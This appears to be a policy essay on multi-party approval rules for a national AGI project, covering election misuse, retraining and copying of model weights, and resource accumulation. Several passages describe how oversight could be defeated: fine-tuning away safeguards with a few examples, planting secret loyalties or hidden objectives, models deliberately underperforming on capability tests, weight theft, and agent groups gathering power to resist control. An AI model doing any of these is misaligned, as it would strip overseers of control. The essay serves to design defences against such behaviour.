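Before the congressional elections of November 2026, Hatch Act complaints named at least nine of the fifteen cabinet secretaries, several of whom had spoken at Republican rallies. IBTimes UK's *Nine of Trump's 15 Cabinet Secretaries Accused of Breaking Federal Law* notes that no finding had established a violation. Officials said that they were campaigning in a personal capacity and that lawyers had cleared their appearances. The problem is not confined to one party. Campaign Legal Center's *Enforcing the Hatch Act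 in the Lead-Up to the 2026 Midterms* notes that the Office of Special Counsel found that housing secretaries under Presidents Obama and Biden also broke the law. Enforcement can come too late to affect an election, since a penalty imposed afterward can't change the result, and Newhouse (2026), in *Hatch Act complaints against Trump officials continue to pile up*, reported in September that some investigations had lasted nearly a year.

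### "Paid for by the U.S. government"

American spending laws also forbid agencies to use federal money for "publicity or propaganda". The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, applies the ban to purely partisan messages and obvious self-aggrandisement, according to Common Dreams' *White House Airs 'Illegal' Trump Propaganda Ad*.

In September 2026 the government began showing television ads that praised President Trump. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. government foots bill for television advertisement featuring Trump's midterm messaging* (2026) put the cost of airing the first at $14,000. CBS News' *Can the government use taxpayer money for political commercials?* cited an advertising tracker's later estimate of about $2.5 million for the ad campaign. The White House called the ads public service announcements because Trump was not on the ballot and the ads did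 not ask viewers to do anything. But CBS News found that one was nearly identical to a 2024 campaign ad, minus the closing appeal. If a definition of electoral use depends on an appeal for votes, officials can avoid it by removing the appeal.

The White House also defended the ads by comparing them with those of earlier administrations, but legal experts questioned this defence (Gore, Farley and Robertson, 2026, *Experts Question the White House's Defense of Taxpayer-Funded Ads*). The Bush administration's ads for its Medicare law promoted one of its main achievements, but they also told older people about changes to their health insurance. Most government advertising mixes information with claims of credit in this way, so a ban on "purely" partisan messages is easy to avoid.

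Bauer (2026), in *The Illegality of Trump's Taxpayer-Funded "Public Service Announcements"*, expected any consequences to depend on Congress. Public Trust Tracker's *TV ad "Paid for by the U.S. Government" before the midterms* (2026) reports that by 25 November two federal courts were also involved, and Trump had said that he and his political fund would pay for future ads.

A few days before the election, the Social Security Administration and the tax authority emailed people who had online accounts with them. One message credited "President Trump's historic tax cuts" with letting Americans keep more of their earnings, according to Truthout's *Federal Agencies Use Internal List to Send Pro-Trump Email Blast Before Election*. The tax authority described its email as informational. The agencies had these addresses because people need pensions and have to pay tax. An AGI system could use the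 same list to send each person a different message based on their tax return.

### Rules that start on a fixed date

The United Kingdom relies more on restrictions timed to elections. In the weeks before a general election, ministers stay in office but by convention postpone major new decisions where they can, and departments pause most advertising. Before the 4 July 2024 election, this period began on 25 May.

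For referendums, the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 bars ministers and departments from publishing material about the question on the ballot during the last 28 days before the vote, although they may answer specific requests for information. Officials can follow this rule by checking the date and what the material is about, without having to judge anyone's motives.

But a government can act before the ban begins. In April 2016 the British government began sending households a leaflet that argued for staying in the European Union, at a cost of about £9.3 million. The referendum was on 23 June, so the 28-day ban had not begun. The benefit of starting early depends on how long persuasion lasts.

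### How well does AI persuade?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, without being told which it was, and rated the proposal again. These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

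| Human persuaders | Gain in agreement over the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart.

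In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

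These results do not show that AI can decide an election. Nobody in the experiments voted, and the conversations were about policies, not candidates. A shift of 1.9 points in average agreement does not mean that 1.9% of voters would change sides. The participants were paid volunteers, and most voters would probably not spend 14 minutes chatting about politics with a stranger. In a real campaign, the other side could use AI too.

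Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. This favours a government, which has most people's contact details. A thousand canvassers working eight hours a day would need 29 days to hold a million 14-minute conversations, while an AGI system with enough computing power could hold them in an evening. The follow-up suggests that if a restriction made a government stop months before an election, only a small part of the effect would remain by the vote. But the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last longer.

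### What AI companies forbid

Developers' rules differ in how much political work they forbid. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits all political campaigning and lobbying, as well as election interference. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it revised its policy to allow ordinary political writing but forbid deception and the targeting of individual voters. Google's policy of December 2024 is even narrower on elections, and mainly forbids misleading people about democratic processes. The companies revise these policies often, so some details may have changed.

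Suppose a party wants an honest leaflet for all voters and honest messages tailored to each voter's psychological profile. OpenAI's policy would rule out both. Anthropic's would allow the leaflet but not the profiles. Google's election clause would not clearly forbid either, though its privacy rules might.

None of these policies lets several parties approve an exception. They also work only if the company is willing to refuse its customer. A national AGI project that owned its system would write its own policy, so protection would have to come from law.

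### Would approval be safer than a ban?

An approval rule can be vaguer than a ban, because the approvers can judge hard cases. But if five of the seven approvers were enough to give consent and the governing party chose those five, it could approve the use of the system for its own election campaign.

If opposition parties instead chose three members, the government would need at least one of their votes, but the three together could block anything, including a useful reminder to register to vote. The US Federal Election Commission has this weakness because no more than three of its six members may belong to one party and most decisions need four votes. It has often split three to three, and in 2025 it lost so many members that it could not make those decisions.

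A ban avoids both problems, but since nobody can grant an exception, it needs a much sharper definition than "partisan". It should depend on things an auditor can find in the request, the data or the answer:

> The system must refuse to predict which party or candidate an identifiable person will support. It must refuse to write or send messages to the public that praise or attack a domestic party, candidate or elected official. It must not use voting results, polls or party membership to decide who receives public money or services, or whom to investigate. No approver may waive these rules.

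The second sentence would ban the television ads, even if they didn't ask for votes. It would also stop a speechwriter from using the system to write a harmless joke about the opposition, but the joke can be written without the system. The third would stop the health minister from choosing clinics by their effect on seats. He could try to get around it by using income or age as a substitute for party support, so auditors should compare the clinics he chooses with the waiting lists.

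Lawful work that could still tilt an election would need approval. The system would need approval to send unrequested messages to more than 10,000 people in the 90 days before a vote, except for urgent warnings such as flood alerts. An email that said only "your taxes have fallen" would not break the ban, but it would need approval. For these decisions, the five votes should include at least one from an approver chosen by the governing party and one from an approver chosen by the opposition.

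### Sorting six uses

| Use | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Translating voter information | Free, if election officials wrote the text |
| Cleaning voter rolls | Approval of the method |
| Drawing district maps | Approval of the final map and the method |
| Timing benefit payments | Free on the usual schedule; approval for changes near an election |
| Modelling voters for a campaign | Banned |
| Investigating an opponent | Approval by independent people; open-ended searches banned |

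**Translating voter information** helps eligible people vote, and delaying it could leave them without instructions on election day. But a government could translate the instructions only into languages whose speakers tend to support it. A wrong date could also stop thousands of people from voting. The law should therefore set the list of languages, and election officials should check every date and address.

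**Cleaning voter rolls** means removing people who have died or moved away. If the system wrongly removed one name in a thousand from a roll of ten million, 10,000 eligible people could lose their vote. By comparison, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The data used to check the rolls could also reach people with a stake in the result. Truthout reports that, according to the Justice Department, a member of the government's cost-cutting team signed an agreement to give Social Security data to a group seeking to overturn election results.

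A party that benefits from an outdated voter roll could use its approval votes to delay an update. Approvers should therefore consider the matching method early and check a sample of its results. US law already requires states to finish most systematic removals of voters from the rolls at least 90 days before a federal election.

The system could draw a million **district maps** that all meet the legal requirements and pick the one that would win the ruling party the most seats. The ban would not cover this, because a map does not distribute money or services. The system should draw maps without party data, and independent experts should then use that data to test the maps for bias.

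Cross-party approval may fail for redistricting because both parties want safe seats. In 2001 California's legislature passed maps that protected sitting members, with support from both parties. In 2004, none of the 153 state legislative and congressional seats up for election changed party. California later gave the job of drawing maps to a commission of five Democrats, five Republicans and four people from neither party, and required at least three votes from each group to approve a map. An AGI rule could copy this arrangement, though voters set aside the commission's congressional maps in 2025 after Texas redrew its own.

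**Benefit payments** should go out on their normal dates without needing approval. If a minister wants to bring forward a winter payment from December to the week before an October election, the approvers should ask why. Using opinion polls to choose the date should be banned, even if the approvers agree to it. Waiting for approval may hurt people who need money urgently, and opposition approvers may not want the government to get credit for helping them. The approvers could reduce the delay by agreeing to a formula in advance, such as an extra payment after any week of freezing weather.

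**Modelling voters for a campaign** has no public purpose that would justify an exception. Even if a governing party could buy similar modelling from a company, the ban would still matter, because a company does not have everyone's tax and health records and its AI may be weaker. Sharing the system with every party, as Forethought suggests for strategic AI, would be fairer but would not protect voters from profiling, and the system's operators might see every campaign's plans.

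**Investigating an opponent** is the hardest use to classify, since politicians do commit crimes. Forethought warns that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and that cheap AI labour could let them enforce the law selectively against opponents. Suppose a candidate has filed 1,000 official forms and made mistakes in five of them. An AGI system that read them all could find those mistakes, enough for a week of bad press, while nobody would search the forms of a minister who had made just as many.

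The ban should therefore cover requests to find anything a politician has done wrong, but an investigator with evidence of a particular offence could ask for approval to examine relevant records. A judge and a prosecutor whom the government cannot dismiss should decide, because party nominees might protect a colleague or pursue a rival. These rules give politicians a protection that ordinary suspects lack, and they may slow a justified case. The investigator could still make the usual inquiries without the AGI system while waiting.

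## When should changing, replacing or copying the system need approval?

The draft rules on force, surveillance and elections all depend on the system pausing when a request needs approval, but someone who can change the system can remove the pause. In the invented government, a minister who wanted to identify the marchers would need five approvers to consent. A technician could instead retrain the model over a weekend so that it no longer paused, or copy the model weights to a computer the approvers didn't know about. Whoever held the copy could use it without anyone's approval, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that nobody can take back stolen weights.

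Replacing the system can do as much damage, though more slowly. Forethought describes a company head who orders AI researchers to give the next generation of systems a secret loyalty, a hidden aim of serving him while appearing to follow the law. That generation helps design the next and passes the loyalty on, until a military buys a system that has it. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide an aim until they can act on it.

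Changes to the system warrant stricter approval than most uses of it because an improper change can affect every later request, whereas an improper search harms the people named in it.

### Six acts and what a rule could measure

| Act | What the project could measure | What that would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training a successor | Compute planned and used, test results | A successor that learns cheaply from the old system's answers |
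| Further training | Compute, number of examples, whether the weights changed | How much a small change matters |
| Altering the model specification | Every changed word | Whether the system follows the new text |
| Changing tools or memory | Which accounts, data and machines the system can reach, and what it stores | What it can do by combining them |
| Removing safeguards | Which monitors are running, how many forbidden test requests the system refuses | Forbidden requests that the test leaves out |
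| Transferring weights | Data leaving the data centre, number of copies | A disk in somebody's pocket |

The project can check whether a model's weights have changed, for example through further training, by using a digital fingerprint. This is a short number calculated from the whole file of weights, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change it. Forethought suggests taking the fingerprint straight after training and keeping it in several safe places. The project could then refuse to run any model on official work unless its fingerprint matched the last approved one, which would make it easy to recognise when a changed model was being put into use.

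A fingerprint doesn't show what changed, though, or reveal a secret loyalty that was there from the start. It also doesn't cover tools, memory or written instructions, which can change what a system does without altering its weights. If the system keeps notes between tasks, a single false note that the approvers have cleared all the interior ministry's searches might stop it from pausing for approval.

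The number of words changed in the model specification is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Suppose the specification requires the system to follow "lawful instructions", and someone changes this to "instructions that a minister certifies as lawful". The change adds only a few words but lets ministers decide what the system treats as legal.

### Europe's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), another company that modifies the model becomes a provider too if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

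A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of a legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model counted as a systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it did not. The guidelines are not binding, and a company that exceeds the limit takes on duties such as documentation but does not need anyone's consent.

The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose the invented government's system has a trillion parameters and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so the one-third threshold is 10^26. The technician retrains it on 100,000 examples of obeying the minister without pausing, each 1,000 tokens long. This takes 6 × 10^20 operations,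 about 170,000 times less than the threshold.

He might need far fewer examples than that. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than twenty cents. That model is old, and companies can check what their customers train a model to do, but a government that held the weights could skip those checks.

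The test misses small changes partly by design. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the high threshold is meant to spare most developers who fine-tune a model. Another gap would matter more to a national AGI project. Anything the original provider does after the main training run counts as work on the same model, however much compute it takes. This makes sense for the Commission, because the original provider already has duties throughout the model's life. But if a project used the same test to decide when changes need approval, it would exempt the people with the most access to the system.

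The counting rules could also let a successor stay under the compute limit. When a new model learns to copy the abilities of a "parent" model, a method called distillation, the developer need not count the compute that trained the parent. Estimates may also be off by 30%, so a run reported at 90% of the limit could be at 117%.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, member countries would need the project's approval to train any model of their own with more than 10^27 operations. Because this threshold is fixed, countries could easily plan for it. They would also have to accept checks that the model was not becoming able to meaningfully automate AI research.

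However, better algorithms achieve more with the same compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 operations to train today would need an eighth as many in two years, and a country could build it without seeking approval.

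Progress could be much faster if AI systems did the research. MacAskill imagines American leaders coming to believe that algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If that happened, a model that had needed 10^27 operations to train would need 10^22, which is below the 10^23 at which the European Commission normally begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

Both limits can change. The Commission may adjust the Act's thresholds as algorithms improve. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. MacAskill lets the project set his limit, but changing it isn't on his list of major decisions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could apparently raise it alone.

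Hastings-Woodhouse prefers to measure "effective compute", which also counts gains in efficiency. A run with twice the compute and an algorithm twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. She wants technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. She says OpenAI's safety framework set the factor at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. Over a hundredfold increase, these factors would trigger six, three and two reports respectively.

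Someone still has to estimate the gain in efficiency, and the people most qualified to do so work for the project. Tests of a model's capabilities are a useful check on their estimate, but a model that can tell it is being tested may deliberately do badly.

### Research that looks the same either way

Forethought admits that it is hard to restrict dangerous AI research without making models much less useful for legitimate work. To find out whether auditors can detect a secret loyalty, for instance, somebody has to train a model that has one.

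For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Someone planning to misuse such a model could have requested it in the same words. Testing for dangerous abilities creates a similar problem, because it may require a version of the system that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

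Forethought suggests either logging such research for later review or requiring several people to approve it first. Neither rule depends on telling honest researchers from plotters. Projects that use a lot of compute could need more signatures and a deeper review, because they are more likely to produce a powerful model that lacks safeguards or has a loyalty nobody else can detect. Forethought doesn't specify the amount of compute or the number of signatures.

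Reviewing a log works when the project can undo the actions that the review uncovers. If a reviewer discovers on Thursday that somebody trained a disloyal model on Monday, the project can delete the model, provided that it hasn't left the laboratory or helped to train another model. The review would come too late if somebody had copied the weights on Monday.

Requiring more signatures as compute grows makes sense for training a successor, but it would miss the removal of safeguards, which may take only ten training examples. For changes that need little compute, it would be better to base approval on where the model will be used next. Researchers could build a disloyal model in a sealed laboratory without approval if they logged the work, but several people would have to consent before anyone used it outside. Under this rule, approvers would not have to guess what the researchers intended.

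### Any six of nine

For copying, MacAskill proposes a technical safeguard as well as a rule. If feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the nine founding countries, so that nobody could unlock the weights unless two-thirds of the founders (six countries) agreed.

Splitting an encryption key is easier than splitting the weights. The project encrypts the weights with a key, which is one long secret number, and divides the key into nine shares so that any six shares, but no fewer, are enough to rebuild it. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

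Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a slope at random, say 3, draws the line y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points fix a straight line, so any two people can draw it and see that it crosses the y-axis at 7. A person with one point can draw a line through it that crosses the y-axis at any number, so the point alone doesn't reveal the secret.

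Six of nine works in the same way with a curve:

y = S + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

S is the secret key, and the five other coefficients are random. Each country gets one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve and reveal S. With only five, every possible S still fits some curve, so five countries together know no more about the key than someone with no points. Real systems use arithmetic based on remainders, which makes every value of S equally likely.

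Any six of the nine countries could unlock the weights, and any four could block them by refusing. If four countries lost their shares, nobody could unlock the weights again. No country has a veto, so six of the other eight could unlock the weights without the United States, which would itself need five partners however much equity it held. MacAskill includes this lock in his summary but not in his draft treaty.

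Locking the weights does very little once they are decrypted. Chips can normally run a model only with decrypted weights, so a system that answers a million requests a day would have to stay unlocked day and night. Six countries might unlock it for medical research, but the key can't limit the system to that use. The data centre's operators could use it for something else or copy it, and locking the original again would not affect the copy.

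The project could release the key only to special chips that run approved software and hide the weights from their operators. The countries would then have to trust the chips and their makers. Cryptographers also have methods for computing on data that stays encrypted, but these are still far too slow for a large model.

### Who can reach the weights now

Anthropic and OpenAI already require more than one person for some access to model weights, according to their own documents. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended that nobody have permanent access to the most critical systems, and that employees instead ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among its security measures. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*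 (2024) says that several people must approve before anyone gets access to the storage that holds its research models' weights.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the places where it keeps model weights. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and sending it at ten megabits per second would take more than eighteen days. The limit gives security staff time to notice a theft, whether a person or the model itself is sending the data.

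These measures mainly protect against thieves and careless or dishonest employees. The security standard Anthropic adopted in 2025 did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders who already had access to systems that process weights. Two colleagues who report to the same executive are also a weak check on that executive, and Forethought wants security that works against even the most senior insiders. The companies may have changed their practices since they wrote these documents, and outsiders have few ways to verify those practices.

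### When AI systems do the research

Rules about training a successor are easiest to apply when a few people start a few large runs. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would vote when such a run is about to start. The rules become harder to apply once AI systems do much of the research because, she warns, the systems can copy themselves until they outnumber the people overseeing them.

She observed in 2025 that AI companies had no detailed, externally verifiable plans for using automated researchers, despite strong incentives to use them to improve their own models. For a government project, she wants the board to approve firm limits on AI systems' authority. Even if people choose the direction of the research, a system can strain a project's approval rules by running many experiments.

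Suppose a new model arrives every six months and the approvers study each one for a few weeks. If research sped up thirtyfold, as Hastings-Woodhouse imagines, a new model would arrive every six days. She estimates that people might need thirty times as many hours to review the work, and wants a hard limit on the speed-up so that reviewers can keep pace. It would also be harder to separate training from use if the system retrained itself each day on what it had learned. There might be hundreds of small modifications and no obvious moment when a successor began.

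OpenAI said in September 2026 that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. The project would need consent to keep going, and a run would stop if the consent expired, so approvers would not have to identify the moment when a model became dangerous. But a safety case works as multi-party approval only if people outside the development team can reject it.

### A draft trigger

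For the invented government, the rule might read:

Five of the seven approvers must consent before the project puts a new or retrained model into official use, changes the model specification, turns off a safeguard, or gives the system access to a new kind of data, money or equipment. Five must also consent before a training run uses more than a tenth of the current system's effective compute, and again after every doubling or every 90 days, whichever comes first. All seven must consent before a copy of the weights leaves the approved data centres. In a sealed laboratory, staff may run smaller experiments and remove safeguards if they log the work, but no one may use a model from these experiments to train a successor. Any member of staff may halt a run or restore the last approved version. These rules apply whether a person or the system itself makes the change.

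The technician could still retrain a model over the weekend, but only in the laboratory. The new version's fingerprint would not match the approved one, so the project's computers would not run it on the ministry's requests until five approvers agreed. The people who maintain the fingerprint check should not work for the technician's department, or he might be able to replace the approved fingerprint as well.

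Memory needs different treatment, because a system that takes notes changes slightly with every task and nobody could vote on each note. The approvers could decide what kinds of notes the system may keep and for how long. The system should check the approvers' own records to confirm who has approved a request, and never rely on its notes for this.

Suppose staff discover that a phrase makes the system skip the pause for approval. They could immediately restore the last approved version, but it might have the same flaw, and halting the system could delay hospital forecasts and pension payments. The approvers could agree in advance that two people from separate teams may install an urgent repair that stays in place for up to 72 hours.

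Permanent changes to the system's limits should need approval, whether they add limits or remove them. Even a new limit could do harm, for example by making the system refuse to help auditors or opposition legislators.

If all seven approvers must agree before weights can leave the data centre, any one of them can block a transfer. A fire or an attack could make a transfer urgent, so the approvers should choose a backup data centre before the system goes into use and keep an encrypted copy there.

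## When should gaining resources and influence need approval?

A project can become very powerful without triggering the draft rules on force, surveillance, elections or changes to the system. It might buy more computers every few months, take over the payroll of one ministry after another, and become the first place ministers go for advice. Each step could be sensible, but after three years whoever directed the project might be able to bring the government to a halt.

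Requiring approval to accumulate resources could catch a growing ability to seize power, because money, computing power, contracts and dependent institutions help with almost any later aim. A leader who wants to rig an election and one who wants to cure a disease both need computing power, so approvers can monitor it without guessing the aim. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only once they have a clear opportunity. If so, there may be no plot to discover while the opportunity is growing.

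### Who gains?

The system itself might gain resources by renting servers, opening accounts or starting extra copies of itself to help it finish a task. Auditors could look for computing power and money that no named official had approved.

The project gains resources or influence when its budget grows or more agencies come to rely on it. Its managers may want this for ordinary reasons, such as better pay and more interesting work.

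A leader can gain influence even if the project stays the same size. Suppose the president's office goes from using 1% of the system's computing power to using 30%. The project would have the same number of computers, but other agencies would have lost much of their access. Forethought warns that officials could demand exclusive use of the best AI on grounds of security or productivity. It also wants AI developers to share information about how they use their computing power, which would make such a shift visible.

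### Five per cent of the shares

American securities law addresses a similar risk, that an investor could quietly buy control of a company before other shareholders noticed. Investors who own more than 5% of a public company's voting shares must disclose their stake. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cut the deadline for the fuller of its two disclosure forms from ten calendar days to five business days, according to *Shorter Filing Deadlines and Expanded Disclosure*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer.

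The law treats an investor who can vote or sell shares as their owner, even if the shares are in someone else's name. It also treats people who act together as a single owner. If four funds with 2% each agree to vote together, they hold 8% as a group and must disclose it. Jenner & Block's *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* explains that any shares a member buys later count towards the group's total.

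It can be hard to prove that a group exists when nobody has signed an agreement. The SEC proposed new rules on this but issued guidance instead, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC amends Section 13 beneficial ownership reporting rules*. It also dropped a proposal to treat more holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners, according to McDermott's *Final SEC Rules Amending Schedule 13G and 13D Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. These contracts pay out when a share price rises but don't give the holder any shares. An AGI project could find a similar gap by renting a private company's data centre, which could let it use thousands more computers without owning any more.

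The penalty for late disclosure can also be small compared with the gain. The SEC alleged that Elon Musk missed a March 2022 deadline to disclose that he owned more than 5% of Twitter, and so underpaid for later share purchases by at least $150 million. He held about 9% when he disclosed his stake in April. In May 2026 a trust linked to him agreed to pay $1.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Musk's trust agrees to pay $1.5M to end SEC lawsuit*). That is 1% of the alleged saving. A judge approved the deal in July despite "significant misgivings" (Bramwell, 2026, *U.S. Judge Allows SEC-Musk Deal Despite ‘Significant Misgivings’*).

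A fine would deter a national AGI project even less, because taxpayers would pay it. It would be safer if the government's purchasing office could not complete an order until the approvers had consented.

### Mergers and the meaning of control

In the U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a* requires companies planning a large enough merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and then normally wait 30 days before completing it. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they need a court order to stop the deal.

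The threshold rose to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). Between that figure and $535.5 million, notice is required only if the companies are large enough. The FTC revises these amounts every year in line with national output, so inflation doesn't gradually bring small deals under the rule. The threshold also applies to what the buyer would hold after the deal, including what it already owns, rather than to each purchase alone.

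Several exemptions would let an AGI project grow without reporting it. Companies need not report goods they buy in the ordinary course of business, which could include a billion dollars' worth of computer chips. Transfers to or from a federal agency are also exempt, so an agency could hand over a whole data centre. The FTC has acknowledged that it is sometimes unclear whether a lease, a management contract or an exclusive licence counts as an acquisition. These exemptions make sense in a competition law, since routine purchases such as office supplies rarely create a monopoly.

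For merger purposes, the FTC defines control as holding at least half of a company's voting shares or having a contractual right to name at least half of its directors. This is easy to check, but an investor with 40% can often run a company whose other shareholders are scattered and rarely vote.

The rules for reviewing foreign investment in American businesses use a broader definition. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised". A foreign fund with 7% of a company's shares controls the company if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 13% of the shares and one of seven board seats does not control the company if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders.

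The broader definition suits an AGI project better, because the project would rarely own shares in the institutions that depend on it. If a pensions agency could not pay anyone without the system, the project would have power over the agency even if it never made a threat. But identifying this kind of dependence requires studying contracts and working practices, which takes much longer than counting shares.

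### Agents that gather power

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and argues that AGI may first appear as a network of weaker AI agents that divide work among themselves. A group of these agents might acquire enough resources to outcompete the others and resist attempts to control it.

Their remedy is to have agents trade inside a controlled market, separate from the open internet. No agent, group of agents or owner should gain outsized power or computing resources there, and overseers should inspect any that seek power excessively. If one group started to monopolise resources, automatic controls could slow it down, limit its share or isolate it. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to its legal owner, and so would any agents it created. This resembles the SEC's group rule in that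 an owner could not hide growth by spreading it across many agents.

Tomašev and colleagues don't say how much power counts as outsized. They warn that advanced agents would learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend that overseers use measures that change over time and keep the exact triggers secret. Secrecy is harder for a government, because its officials are entitled to know what the law requires of them. A government could publish the limits but keep secret when auditors will visit and which accounts they will check.

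Tomašev and colleagues suggest identifying powerful agents by adapting methods for measuring power in social networks. One well-known measure, which the sociologist Linton Freeman published in 1977, counts how often someone lies on the shortest route between two other people. The invented government has forty agencies, or 780 pairs. If agencies shared information only through the AGI system, it would lie between every pair and score 780. If twenty agencies kept direct links with one another, 190 pairs could bypass the system, and its score would fall to 590.

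But an ordinary email server could also score 780, and its influence isn't a concern. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to combine network measures with information about what each agent can do and which tools it has.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) offers a more theoretical measure, defining power as how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. Suppose an agent can choose one of several outcomes, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1, depending on the agent's goal. The best of *n* outcomes is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so the agent can expect 0.5 with one outcome available, 0.75 with three and 0.9 with nine. The formula shows why extra options help with most goals, but no auditor could list every outcome open to a real government project.

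### Four things to measure

For a national AGI project, four cruder measures would be more practical.

| Measure | How auditors could check it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of government computing power | Count the chips and compare the total with electricity use | Computers rented through a contractor |
| Spending outside appropriations, meaning money the legislature has not voted | Compare payments with the budget | Gifts, and bills that someone else pays |
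| Agencies that cannot work without the system | Disconnect one agency at a time in a planned test | Skills that staff are gradually losing |
| Access to officials | Count conversations and briefing papers | Whether officials follow the advice |

Computing power is the easiest resource to audit, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Auditors would have to measure different chips in a common unit, since a new chip may do as much work as several old ones. They should also attribute computers to whoever controls them, even if someone else owns them.

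Spending outside appropriations deserves scrutiny even when the sums are small. In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials used profits from secret arms sales to Iran to fund Nicaraguan rebels after Congress had restricted funding for the rebels. A project that earned its own income could escape the legislature's control in the same way. Auditors can follow payments through the project's own accounts, but they would need legal powers to examine its contractors' accounts.

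An agency's dependence on the system is harder to measure. An auditor might ask whether the agency could go 72 hours without the system and still do the work the law requires. Managers may say yes because they have an untested backup plan. A planned test would give a better answer, though it would have to avoid days when pensions are due.

Access to officials is the hardest to audit. If the system writes briefings for thirty ministers and they accept 95% of its recommendations, it may have too much influence, or it may just give good advice. Auditors could ask independent staff to advise on a sample of the same questions and compare their advice with the system's, but a difference would not prove manipulation. Measuring access to officials can help approvers decide where to look, but the measure is too vague to determine when approval is required.

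Auditors should not rely on the AGI system for any of these figures. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AI agents themselves, could capture the bodies meant to oversee them.

### From 20% to 45%

Suppose the invented government has 110,000 identical chips, of which the AGI project controls 22,000, or 20%. The project's share has been steady, but it then starts buying 5,000 more chips every three months, at £20,000 each. Other agencies keep their 88,000 and buy no more.

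| Months since the start | Project's chips | Project's share | Rise over the previous 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22,000 | 20.0% | 0 points |
| 6 | 32,000 | 26.7% | 6.7 points |
| 12 | 42,000 | 32.3% | 12.3 points |
| 15 | 47,000 | 34.8% | 11.3 points |
| 24 | 62,000 | 41.3% | 9.0 points |
| 30 | 72,000 | 45.0% | 7.9 points |

Every order costs £100 million and has an ordinary purpose, such as faster hospital forecasts. None of the earlier draft rules would require a vote on any of these orders.

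A trigger based on level might require approval before the project's share passes one-third. The approvers would then vote on the purchase in month 15, which would bring the project to more than twice its starting number of chips. One based on growth might require approval when the share would rise by more than five percentage points in twelve months. It would apply nine months earlier, in month 6, when the project would have 15,000 fewer chips.

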